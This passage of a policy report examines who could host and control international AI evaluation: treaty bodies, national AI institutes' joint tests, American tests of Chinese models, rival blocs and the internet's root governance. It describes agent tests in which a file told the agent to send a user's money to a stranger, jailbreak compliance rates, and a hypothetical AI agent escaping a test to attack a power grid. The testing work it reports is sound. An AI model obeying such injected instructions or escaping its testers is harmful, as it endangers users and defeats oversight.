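| Who controls the site? | States keep their data centres under continuous monitoring; the technical body has no named seat | States keep their data centres; the partnership's clusters are in the United States; the agency has no named seat |
| Who controls supplies and knowledge? | The technical body approves chip transfers, the Council approves sales of chip-making equipment, and the two powers receive all information | Allied exporters control chips; the partnership holds the frontier models |
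| Who pays and appoints? | The Council's members do both | The agency's arrangements are open; allies and companies help to pay for the partnership, but the US government leads it |
| Who can refuse or leave at low cost? | The United States and China can block decisions; other states lose their large clusters if they leave | Chip importers lose supplies if they leave; the United States would keep the clusters on its territory |

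The treaty gives China a veto over everything the Council does, whereas Belfield's institutions would probably exclude China at first and might later offer it chips in return for compliance. The two designs treat other countries more alike. A middle-sized country would receive inspectors and perhaps some benefits under either design, but it could not stop the United States from carrying out a decision.

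### Do the chip holders have to be in charge?

The main argument for great-power control is that nobody else can make an agreement binding. Inspectors cannot enter American or Chinese data centres without permission, even if a hundred other governments vote to send them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the closest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both powers stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. A lasting halt therefore requires both countries to stop and to put pressure on others.

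This is a convincing argument that the two powers must consent. It does not show that they must also appoint the director, approve each inspection and control the budget, since a government can agree to admit inspectors it does not direct.

The argument also applies to more than two states. If control over chips justifies a vote, Taiwan and the Netherlands have a strong claim to one through TSMC and ASML. Belfield considers a project by US allies without the United States, which would combine Dutch machines and East Asian chips with researchers from Britain and Canada. He regards it as a poor second choice, mainly because Taiwan, Japan and South Korea depend on American protection against China, and so might not dare to withhold the essential supplies they control.

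The main argument against great-power control is that the inspected states would supervise the inspectors. Suppose Chinese intelligence finds signs of a banned training run at an undeclared site in Nevada. China requests a challenge inspection, the United States votes against it, and the inspection does not take place. Monitoring would continue at declared data centres but would not cover the Nevada site. China could still impose sanctions, or sabotage or bomb the site under the treaty's article on force. A refused inspection could so lead to an attack by one nuclear power on another, with few formal steps in between.

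Defenders of the treaty can partly answer the objection that the United States and China would be supervising themselves. Each country's inspectors and intelligence services would watch the other, and as rivals they would have good reason to look closely. The drafters cite the missile treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other.

But mutual suspicion protects each power only against the other. If both wanted to raise the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP, they could amend the treaty between themselves and give the other members only an explanation. Those members would already have placed their own large clusters under a system the two powers controlled.

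Self-supervision would be a worse problem in an agency of US allies, which would include no rival of the United States. If the agency found that the American partnership had broken a safety rule, its strongest sanction would be to stop the supply of chips, which would require Taiwan to cut off the country it relies on for its defence. The oversight Belfield proposes would therefore depend heavily on whether the United States was willing to accept criticism.

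The treaty could be repaired by denying each Council member a vote on inspections of its own territory. With only two members, however, either government could then order inspections of the other on its own, up to the limit of 20 a year, and neither is likely to sign that. A third member and majority voting would work better. China would then have to persuade one other government that the site in Nevada was suspicious, and the United States could not block the visit alone. The third member would not need to host anything, but it would have to withstand pressure from both powers, so a small state that bought all its chips from one of them would be a poor choice.

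### Proposals that put others in charge

The September 2026 Call asks UN members to explore an institution that could give many more governments a vote than the treaty's Council would. But neither the United States nor China signed the Call, and without them the institution, unlike the Council, would have little control over the chips or the models. Where it would be based is still undecided.

France's proposal went further on rules. According to Belfield, Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, wanted the summit to launch a World AI Organisation that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. She also sought a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and money for computing infrastructure in developing countries. Belfield doesn't mention where the organisation would be based or how it would enforce its standards against states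 that ignored them.

An older plan, published by Trager and colleagues in 2023, would create an International AI Organisation to certify whole jurisdictions, much as existing bodies oversee aviation and shipping. It would check whether a country regulated its companies properly and would leave most inspections of companies to that country. Governments should find this easier to accept, since fewer foreigners would see their data centres, but the evidence about American models would come mostly through an American regulator.

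A certifying body of this kind could work from ordinary offices, so it could choose its seat late and move if the host became difficult. The treaty's technical body would have less freedom to do either. It would test models in its own facilities or in monitored data centres, and it could demand copies of models from developers in every member state, so its host could spy on it.

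## National AI institutes as evaluators of their own and their rivals' models

Neither of these agencies exists, but several governments already test AI models and have done so jointly three times. Their institutes are the closest existing thing to an international evaluator. None needed a treaty to begin, and most can access an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

### A network with no laboratory of its own

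Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They adopted a mission statement, and the United States became the first chair, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* (2024), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American institute's parent agency.

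The network appears to have no budget of its own. Donors pledged more than $11 million at its launch, but the money was for research on AI-generated content, such as ways to detect it, and they were largely funding their own programmes. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, suggested joint funding that could help to set up a secretariat. Members can currently stop taking part if they lose interest.

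China is the most important country outside the network, because its developers are American developers' closest rivals. India and Taiwan are also outside it.

In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became coordinator. Britain's AI minister described the mission as making trust the foundation of progress, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) is more combative, listing practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" among the aims of US participation. Although the other nine members did not write that statement, it would give Chinese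 officials little reason to treat the network as neutral.

The network completed its first best-practice guide at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to choose existing tests, run them and find errors when a program, often another AI model, marks the answers. It does not cover how to interpret results, or how to test safeguards, a model's tendencies or agents, which are AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks on their own. An inspector enforcing a treaty would need to do all four. The members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

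### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They used public question sets that they knew were probably too easy, because they mainly wanted to find out whether all three would get the same score. *A Pilot Testing Exercise* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) reports that their scores differed at first.

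| Institute | School mathematics, % correct | Reading comprehension, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The mathematics gap was mostly an error. The teams exchanged code, read the model's answers together, and found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. In reading comprehension, the teams had chosen different methods on purpose. The American team made the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions.

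None of the three reading scores is wrong, which makes it hard to write a threshold into a treaty. If the limit had been 80, Llama would have exceeded it in the American laboratory but not in the other two. The treaty would have to specify the test, the score and how hard the tester must try to bring out a model's abilities.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network published in February 2025. The members tested Mistral Large, a French model, and Google's Gemma 2 on privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), using questions in ten languages. Anyone could download the weights of both models. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

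Automated marking made the models look roughly equally safe across languages. But when people who knew the languages read the answers, they found errors in the marking, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. A laboratory without a Telugu speaker would have missed the Telugu errors, which is a practical argument for broad membership. The British institute also ran more than 130,000 hacking prompts on Mistral Large, using one public test and one that France had written. Because the members had agreed on the instructions to the model beforehand, they avoided much of the checking that had followed the first exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) records that the United States contributed some analysis.

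The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, and the United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes just under 160 tasks in English, which the members translated into eight other languages. The agents used simulated tools. In some tasks, the agent had to read a file that contained an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, and it passed if it ignored the instruction and did its job.

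The network did not name the two models it tested as agents. The larger one passed about 57% of the tasks in its best language and the smaller one about 35%, compared with up to 99% for conversation in an earlier exercise. These low scores are less alarming than they look, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, in some tasks, if it could not operate the tools.

In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* (2025), two further models acted as judges. They disagreed with human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually by being too lenient. An agency could use such judges to decide which results to examine first, but it could hardly accuse a developer based on their judgments alone.

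Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open models. The models ran into faults in the test computers on between 13% and 40% of the tasks they failed, so UK AISI concluded that the success rates might be too low. In a treaty inspection, such faults would make a dangerous model look safe, and the inspected developer would have no reason to report them.

The network warned readers of its second joint exercise not to treat the results as a sign that any model was safe to release. Members tested models together but did not judge them. Each institute has to make its own arrangements for the strongest unreleased models.

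### Access by permission

Britain founded its institute in 2023. The American institute was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, since autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Both depend on developers to volunteer their models.

The US centre announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That November, it and the British institute published their first parallel pre-release tests of a model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes a description of these as "separate but complementary tests". This approach covered more than running every test twice would have, but it also meant that neither institute fully checked the other's findings.

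In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements with the US centre. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers were giving it versions with weaker safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the centre had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In August the White House completed a framework for voluntary tests of hacking ability, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The White House had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

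Britain's access depended on Washington as well as on the companies. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report summarised in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* (2026). An unnamed senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (2026).

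Anthropic did not give the British institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He said the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Washington had asked for a delay, and British access may continue. But a test before release is useful only if there is time to fix the problems found, so even a delay of a few weeks could make it useless. The request became public the same week that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations presenting Britain as an honest broker on AI.

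A developer that refuses testing by the British institute faces no legal penalty. Britain could change that by law, but *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported signs that it was moving away from compulsory testing. The US centre's agreements are also voluntary, but American developers have more reason to satisfy the US government because it can restrict their exports, as it did with Anthropic earlier in 2026.

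The US centre is poorly placed to use this advantage. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress were asking why.

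Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money. Britain currently has a larger testing budget than the United States, even though the United States has the models.

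Companies may also use private evaluators. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories of a White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. But a company that chooses its own auditor can usually limit what the auditor sees or hire a different one.

### A legal power in Brussels

The European Commission can demand access to general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models through its AI Office. The office first asks the developer for documents. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a serious risk at European level, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the developer's ordinary interface or by other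 technical means, and for source code.

A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal from the European market. The British institute has no comparable powers.

The Commission's power depends on the developer wanting to sell in Europe. If a company offered a model only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the Act would give the Commission little power over it. If a model were already on sale in Europe and the US government told the company not to hand over a version without safeguards, the company would have to choose between a European fine and a dispute with its own government. The AI Office would also need enough skilled testers to use whatever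 access it obtained.

| Evaluator | Who controls the site? | Who controls supplies and knowledge? | Who pays and appoints? | Who can refuse or leave at low cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint network | Each member, in its own laboratory | Members supply experts; the first two tests used open models | Each member, for its own institute | Any member |
| British institute | Britain | Mostly American developers | British government | Developers |
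| US centre | United States | American developers | US government | Developers in law, though they depend on the same government for exports |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Developers, under a legal duty | EU institutions | Developers willing to leave the European market |

### American tests of Chinese models

The US centre could test the leading Chinese models without an agreement because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The American models did better on performance, cost and security, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

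NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many statements that the centre classified as inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, according to the same report.

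The government presented this as a warning to customers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called reliance on such models "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). The centre is part of his department, and the president had ordered the evaluation in his AI plan, which also promotes American technology.

Later reports were more favourable to Chinese developers. In November 2025 the centre judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

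| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| Public software test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% | 79% |
| The centre's own software test (PortBench) | 44% | 78% | 60% |

These figures, which NIST published, include results favorable to DeepSeek, so they do not read like propaganda. DeepSeek's model beat one of Anthropic's strongest in competition mathematics and came close to it in science. But it trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench, almost five times the gap on the public software test.

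The centre wrote PortBench and kept it private so that no developer could train on the questions. This probably makes it a better measure of ability than the public test, since DeepSeek may have trained on material similar to the public questions, deliberately or not. American developers could have done the same. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored 32 points lower on PortBench than on the public test, while DeepSeek dropped 30 points, Opus 4.6 dropped 19 and GPT-5.5 dropped 3. But DeepSeek cannot examine PortBench, so it has to trust an American agency that the questions are fair and that no American company saw them first.

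### Would another evaluator have found the same?

A different evaluator would probably also find an overall capability gap. Epoch AI's index puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind, close to the centre's eight. Epoch AI is also American, but it is independent of the government and uses a different method. Small differences on a single benchmark are less reliable. The three allied institutes' reading comprehension scores for the same model differed by more than nine points, so another laboratory might shrink or widen DeepSeek's seven-point deficit on the public software test just by writing different instructions.

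The jailbreak result is harder to dismiss, because the 86-point gap is much larger than the differences that prompting caused in the joint tests. However, the published figure comes from one technique, and another might have worked better on the American models. The result's importance is also debatable, because a determined criminal who has a model's weights can retrain it to drop its safeguards and would not need a jailbreak. The result matters more for a business that runs DeepSeek's model unchanged and lets the public talk to it.

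The evaluator's nationality matters a great deal for the count of Communist Party narratives. Somebody had to choose the topics and decide which statements were misleading, and the testers worked for a government that disputes many of those topics with Beijing. Some of the statements may well be plainly false, but the centre counted only one government's narratives, and a Chinese agency could count American ones and report the opposite. A neutral evaluator would need a list that covered both governments' narratives, with sources that each side could challenge.

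In early 2025, several Chinese universities and research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's nearest counterpart to the national institutes. That July, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published risk tests of both Chinese and American models. It found that none had crossed what it called red lines, but it put most of them in a warning zone for their ability to persuade people.

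The American and Chinese reports address different questions, so they do not contradict each other. The US centre mostly asked which country's models were better and safer to buy, while the Shanghai laboratory asked whether any model had become dangerous enough to stop. Each government could quote its own country's report without disputing the other's measurements.

For this reason, it would be useful for the British institute to repeat the DeepSeek tests. The weights are public, so it doesn't need permission from Beijing or Washington. Chinese readers might still discount the result because Britain is an American ally, but two matching results would be harder to dismiss than one.

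Chinese and American testers could go further by repeating the network's first exercise. Each could run the same open Chinese and American models with instructions agreed in advance, then exchange code wherever the scores differed. For private questions such as PortBench, each side could commit to its test cryptographically before the other ran it, and reveal the questions afterwards. Since revealed questions could not be reused, the two sides would have to write new ones each time. Neither government would have to admit an inspector or hand over a secret model, but the exercise could not cover the unreleased models that worry governments most.

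## Rival organisations led from Shanghai and Washington

China and the United States have each been recruiting other countries to their own group, and have not tested models together. China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body in Shanghai. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on chips, minerals and AI infrastructure. Neither group's announced tasks include inspecting AI developers, but both affect who could host an inspector, because Washington reportedly wants countries to choose between the two groups.

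### The Shanghai organisation

China proposed WAICO in July 2025 at its annual AI conference. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the same event and published by Xinhua, calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". No government formally announced that it would join until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

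Eight more signed at the end of that month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, as listed in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November China counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of UN membership.

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is not a UN agency, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

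The organisation is not yet fully running. China's legislature ratified its founding agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to do so and would keep working to get the organisation into operation (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Tatar-inform, *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*). This suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined, a clerical job that usually falls to the host or the UN.

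The fullest official account of WAICO's work is Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The priority is to help developing countries use AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. WAICO would also match countries that need AI services with those that can provide them, encourage open-source development and support the UN's role in governance. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards and making different countries' systems work together.

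None of this involves testing frontier models or monitoring compute. Xinhua also assures members that joining will bring no "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but a government that joined on this assurance would not expect inspections of its data centres.

WAICO's work on standards could still affect test results, even if it tests no models itself. In the joint tests of Llama, the score depended partly on the instructions that each institute gave the model. If 38 countries adopted one set of instructions, whoever wrote them would influence which models met a threshold.

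It is unclear how much control China would have over such decisions. The agreement contains rules on the organisation's structure, decisions and membership, but the announcements by Xinhua and the Foreign Ministry leave out the voting rule, the members' shares of the budget and the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. Xinhua mentions sovereign equality, which would fit several voting rules. If each member had one vote and a simple majority decided, China would hold 1 of 38 votes. If decisions required consensus, any member, including China, could block them. If China paid most of the budget, it could have great influence under either rule.

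China already controls the site, and it is probably the only member whose developers are close to the frontier, so most of the advanced models and expertise would also be Chinese. That is reasonable for an organisation that runs training courses, but it would be a serious problem for one that tested models. An American developer would be very unlikely to send its weights to Shanghai, and other countries would wonder how freely the staff could criticise a Chinese developer.

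### Pax Silica

The US State Department describes Pax Silica as covering critical minerals, energy, advanced manufacturing, semiconductors and AI infrastructure, according to Financial Express. Its members include Japan, Australia, South Korea, Kazakhstan and, since February 2026, India. It aims to make Western AI supply chains less dependent on China, as The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI* explains.

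The State Department's description of Pax Silica lists industries, not rules for AI developers, so Financial Express is right that the two groups are not direct equivalents. A country could see no contradiction in joining Pax Silica to obtain chips or attract investment in its mines, and WAICO to train its civil servants and have a say on standards. The Indian Council of World Affairs, a think tank, expected Pax Silica to bring India possible access to computing resources, investment and more geopolitical leverage.

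Pax Silica looks more like the Secure Chips Agreement in Belfield's plan. Its members include Japan and South Korea, two of the suppliers he names. But his agreement would reward countries for passing an inspection, and Pax Silica has no inspector. The condition Washington reportedly wants to attach concerns which other groups a country belongs to.

### Countries that belong to both

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that Washington was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they could not take part in both Pax Silica and China's framework. Financial Express, which summarises the report, attributes the policy to American concern that members of a technology and supply network should remain trusted partners. The message was still being prepared, so the final demand may have been softer or allowed exceptions.

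Kazakhstan would have the most awkward choice. Its deputy prime minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to the Shanghai conference the next day, praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI's future, according to KBC. Financial Express, writing after the Reuters report, still counted Kazakhstan in both groups. China's November total of 38 founding members gives no sign that Kazakhstan had left, since the 29 original signatories and the eight later ones add up to 37.

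Kazakhstan may be able to postpone the decision. A state that signs a treaty subject to ratification is not fully bound until it ratifies. Kazakhstan could therefore leave the agreement unratified, tell Washington that it has not joined and tell Beijing that it intends to. This could work for years if neither government insisted on an answer.

If Washington did insist on a choice, many countries would probably choose Pax Silica, because chips are harder to replace than training courses. Xinhua presents WAICO membership as no obstacle to working with others, so Beijing has not formally demanded a choice. But Kazakhstan borders China and Russia, WAICO's two most powerful members, and could still suffer for leaving. Southeast Asian governments face similar pressure. Indonesia, Laos, Vietnam and Brunei have signed the WAICO agreement, and the South China Morning Post reported in August that Washington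 and Beijing were both seeking more support in the region.

A forced choice would also reduce the number of countries that could host an evaluator trusted by both sides. Suppose Kazakhstan left WAICO to keep its supply of American chips. It could then equip a testing centre, but Chinese officials who had just seen it give in to an American threat could reasonably expect it to give in again if Washington asked it to refuse a Chinese tester's visa. If it stayed in WAICO, Beijing might trust it more, but the centre might have no chips.

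### The American and Chinese positions

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". After meeting Xi in Washington, Trump gave another reason for limiting cooperation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The Irish Times reports all three statements.

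Three arguments support this position better than Trump's remark does. Because American models are ahead, a leak from an inspection could erase much of the United States' lead, while a leak from a rival's inspection would help it little. Countries without frontier models could also vote for rules that slowed American companies, at no loss to themselves. And if China ran a secret site that inspectors missed, the rules would slow the United States, if it obeyed them, but not China.

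This is a good reason not to hand over model weights, but a weaker reason to reject all oversight, because counting chips or storing cryptographic commitments would reveal much less. A lead also does not protect a country from an accident in which its own or a rival's system escapes. The United States can probably get better terms while it leads than if China caught up, though an administration that expects to stay ahead will not find that persuasive.

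Washington objects to giving other governments authority over American companies, not to testing itself. Its own centre tests unreleased models.

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that countries should form a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". He also criticised Pax Silica, saying that "exclusive small circles" forced countries to take sides and helped a few powers monopolise technology. He argued that every country should be free to choose its AI products according to its own needs and the market. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, adds that governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology and badly under-represents developing countries.

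The complaint about representation is fair. Of the ten members of the international network of testing institutes, Kenya is the only one that is not rich. Under American leadership, most countries would have to accept decisions about AI they had no part in making. Xi presents WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call.

China's proposals also serve its interests. American export controls prevent it from buying the best chips, so a free market in AI products would suit it, and a framework based on consensus would let it block any rule it disliked. China did not sign the September Call, which asked for mandatory independent tests before deployment. A country can support global governance for years without admitting an inspector if that governance consists of meetings, training and voluntary standards.

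China's position is still more favourable to an international evaluator than the American position. Fu's framework could include inspections if China agreed to them, whereas Kratsios rejected any such framework. Supporters of a UN body to test frontier models have to persuade Beijing to accept specific duties and Washington to accept any such body.

### A direct line between the two powers

The two governments did agree that September to set up a hotline to alert each other to high-risk AI incidents, according to The Irish Times. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they also agreed to hold a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Trump said he and Xi had not spent much time on AI.

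A hotline between the American and Chinese governments needs no neutral host, because sending messages through an international secretariat would only delay them. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and starts breaking into the computers of a power company in Texas. American officials trace the attack to China and have to decide whether Beijing ordered it. A Chinese official calls, explains that it was an accident and lists the internet addresses the agent is using. The power company can then check the list against its own records and block the agent within minutes.

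Whether the Americans should believe the explanation is another matter. Suppose they think at first that there is a 70% chance of an accident, and that China would certainly call if it were one. If China would make the same call after a deliberate attack, the call tells them nothing and the estimate should stay at 70%. If it would do so only half the time, the estimate rises to about 82%:

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

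A deliberate attacker would be much less likely to make a call that includes information the company could use to stop the attack. If an attacker would make such a call one time in ten, the estimate rises to about 96%. The hotline is therefore most useful when the caller reveals something an attacker would want to keep secret.

But each government decides what to report. If one warned that an agent had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, its rival would learn what the model can do and that the flaw exists. Trump's reason for not opening up applies to that warning too. A government may also not know about an incident if the company has kept it quiet. And if the agent moves on to a hospital in Brazil, Brazilian officials will get no warning from a line between Washington and Beijing unless one of the two governments passes it on.

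Either side can also refuse to answer an AI hotline, and is most likely to do so in a political crisis, when the hotline would be most useful. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, according to the Pentagon.

The dialogue could make the hotline more reliable by agreeing in advance what counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and what the report must contain. It could also organise joint tests of open models. Neither would require a third country, but officials would learn only what the other side decides to tell them. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has proposed an international AI safety body that would draw on nuclear inspections, aviation safety and environmental agreements. He is seeking a meeting with Xi to discuss rules for dangerous models, according to Financial Express.

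After the attack in Texas, American investigators would want to read the agent's logs to see whether a person had ordered the attack. China might refuse because the logs could reveal how the model works, and the Americans would not trust an edited copy. An investigator whom both governments accepted could read the original logs at the Chinese company and report only whether they contained such an order. The investigator could come from a small neutral country or an international body, but would need China's permission to work there.

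## The internet's root: a great-power host that gave up its control

The United States has hosted a body whose work every other country, including China and Russia, depended on. From 1998 to 2016, the US Commerce Department had the final say over each change to the master list behind the internet's naming system. Many governments objected, but no major country left the system, and Washington then gave up this authority without passing it to another government.

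### A short list that everybody uses

Suppose someone in Nairobi opens a Brazilian newspaper's website, whose domain name ends in .br. A computer at her internet provider gets the addresses of the .br servers from a root server, then gets the website's address from those servers. All the root servers publish the same small database, the root zone file, which lists every top-level domain (the last part of a name, such as .br or .com) and the addresses of its servers.

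Somebody has to administer this file, because names work reliably only if each domain has one entry. If two organisations claim to run .br, someone has to choose between them. But anyone can download the file and compare it with the previous day's copy, so an improper change would quickly become obvious.

The administrator also depends on the root servers' operators to use the file. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005), a UN panel, noted that these operators had no formal relationship with any authority. In January 1998 Jon Postel, the Californian researcher who then managed the file, persuaded the operators of most root servers to copy it from his own computer instead of from the US government's contractor. He called this a test and reversed it after the White House objected.

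### The American approval

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, took over Postel's work under agreements with the Commerce Department. To move .br to new servers, for example, the Brazilian organisation that ran the domain sent a request to ICANN. ICANN checked that the request was genuine and that the servers worked. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, then authorised the change. Verisign, an American company, edited the file, and the root servers copied it.

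NTIA's step was mostly procedural, but it gave the United States a veto. NTIA could have blocked Brazil's change or told Verisign to delete Iran's domain, .ir. Sites ending in .ir would then have become unreachable for most users within about two days, as internet providers' stored address records expired. NTIA never deleted a country's domain to punish its government, but other governments could rely only on its promise not to.

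### The challenge at the UN summits

Governments could not agree on this at a UN summit on the information society in Geneva in December 2003, so they asked the Secretary-General to appoint the working group, whose 40 members came from governments, companies and civil society. The group concluded in its report that no single government should have a pre-eminent role in international internet governance. Its members could not agree on a replacement and offered four models. Iran and the European Union then made their own proposals.

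| Proposal in 2005 | Who would oversee the root | What would happen to ICANN |
|---|---|---|
| Working group, model 1 | A council of governments under the UN | It would answer to the council |
| Working group, model 2 | No new oversight body | Its advisory committee of governments might gain influence |
| Working group, model 3 | A council in which governments lead | It would get a host-country agreement |
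| Working group, model 4 | A committee that an intergovernmental council appoints | It would become an international body linked to the UN, with a host-country agreement |
| Iran | A council of governments under the UN | It would answer to the council and get a UN-style host-country agreement |
| European Union | Governments would agree on procedures for changes | Existing bodies would keep the daily work |

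A host-country agreement is the same thing as a headquarters agreement. Three of the six proposals would have left ICANN in a host state while limiting that state's power over it.

On 30 June, before the working group reported, the United States promised in NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) to do nothing that might harm the naming system and therefore to "maintain its historic role in authorizing changes". Other governments also wanted the system kept from harm, but they wanted the United States to give up that role.

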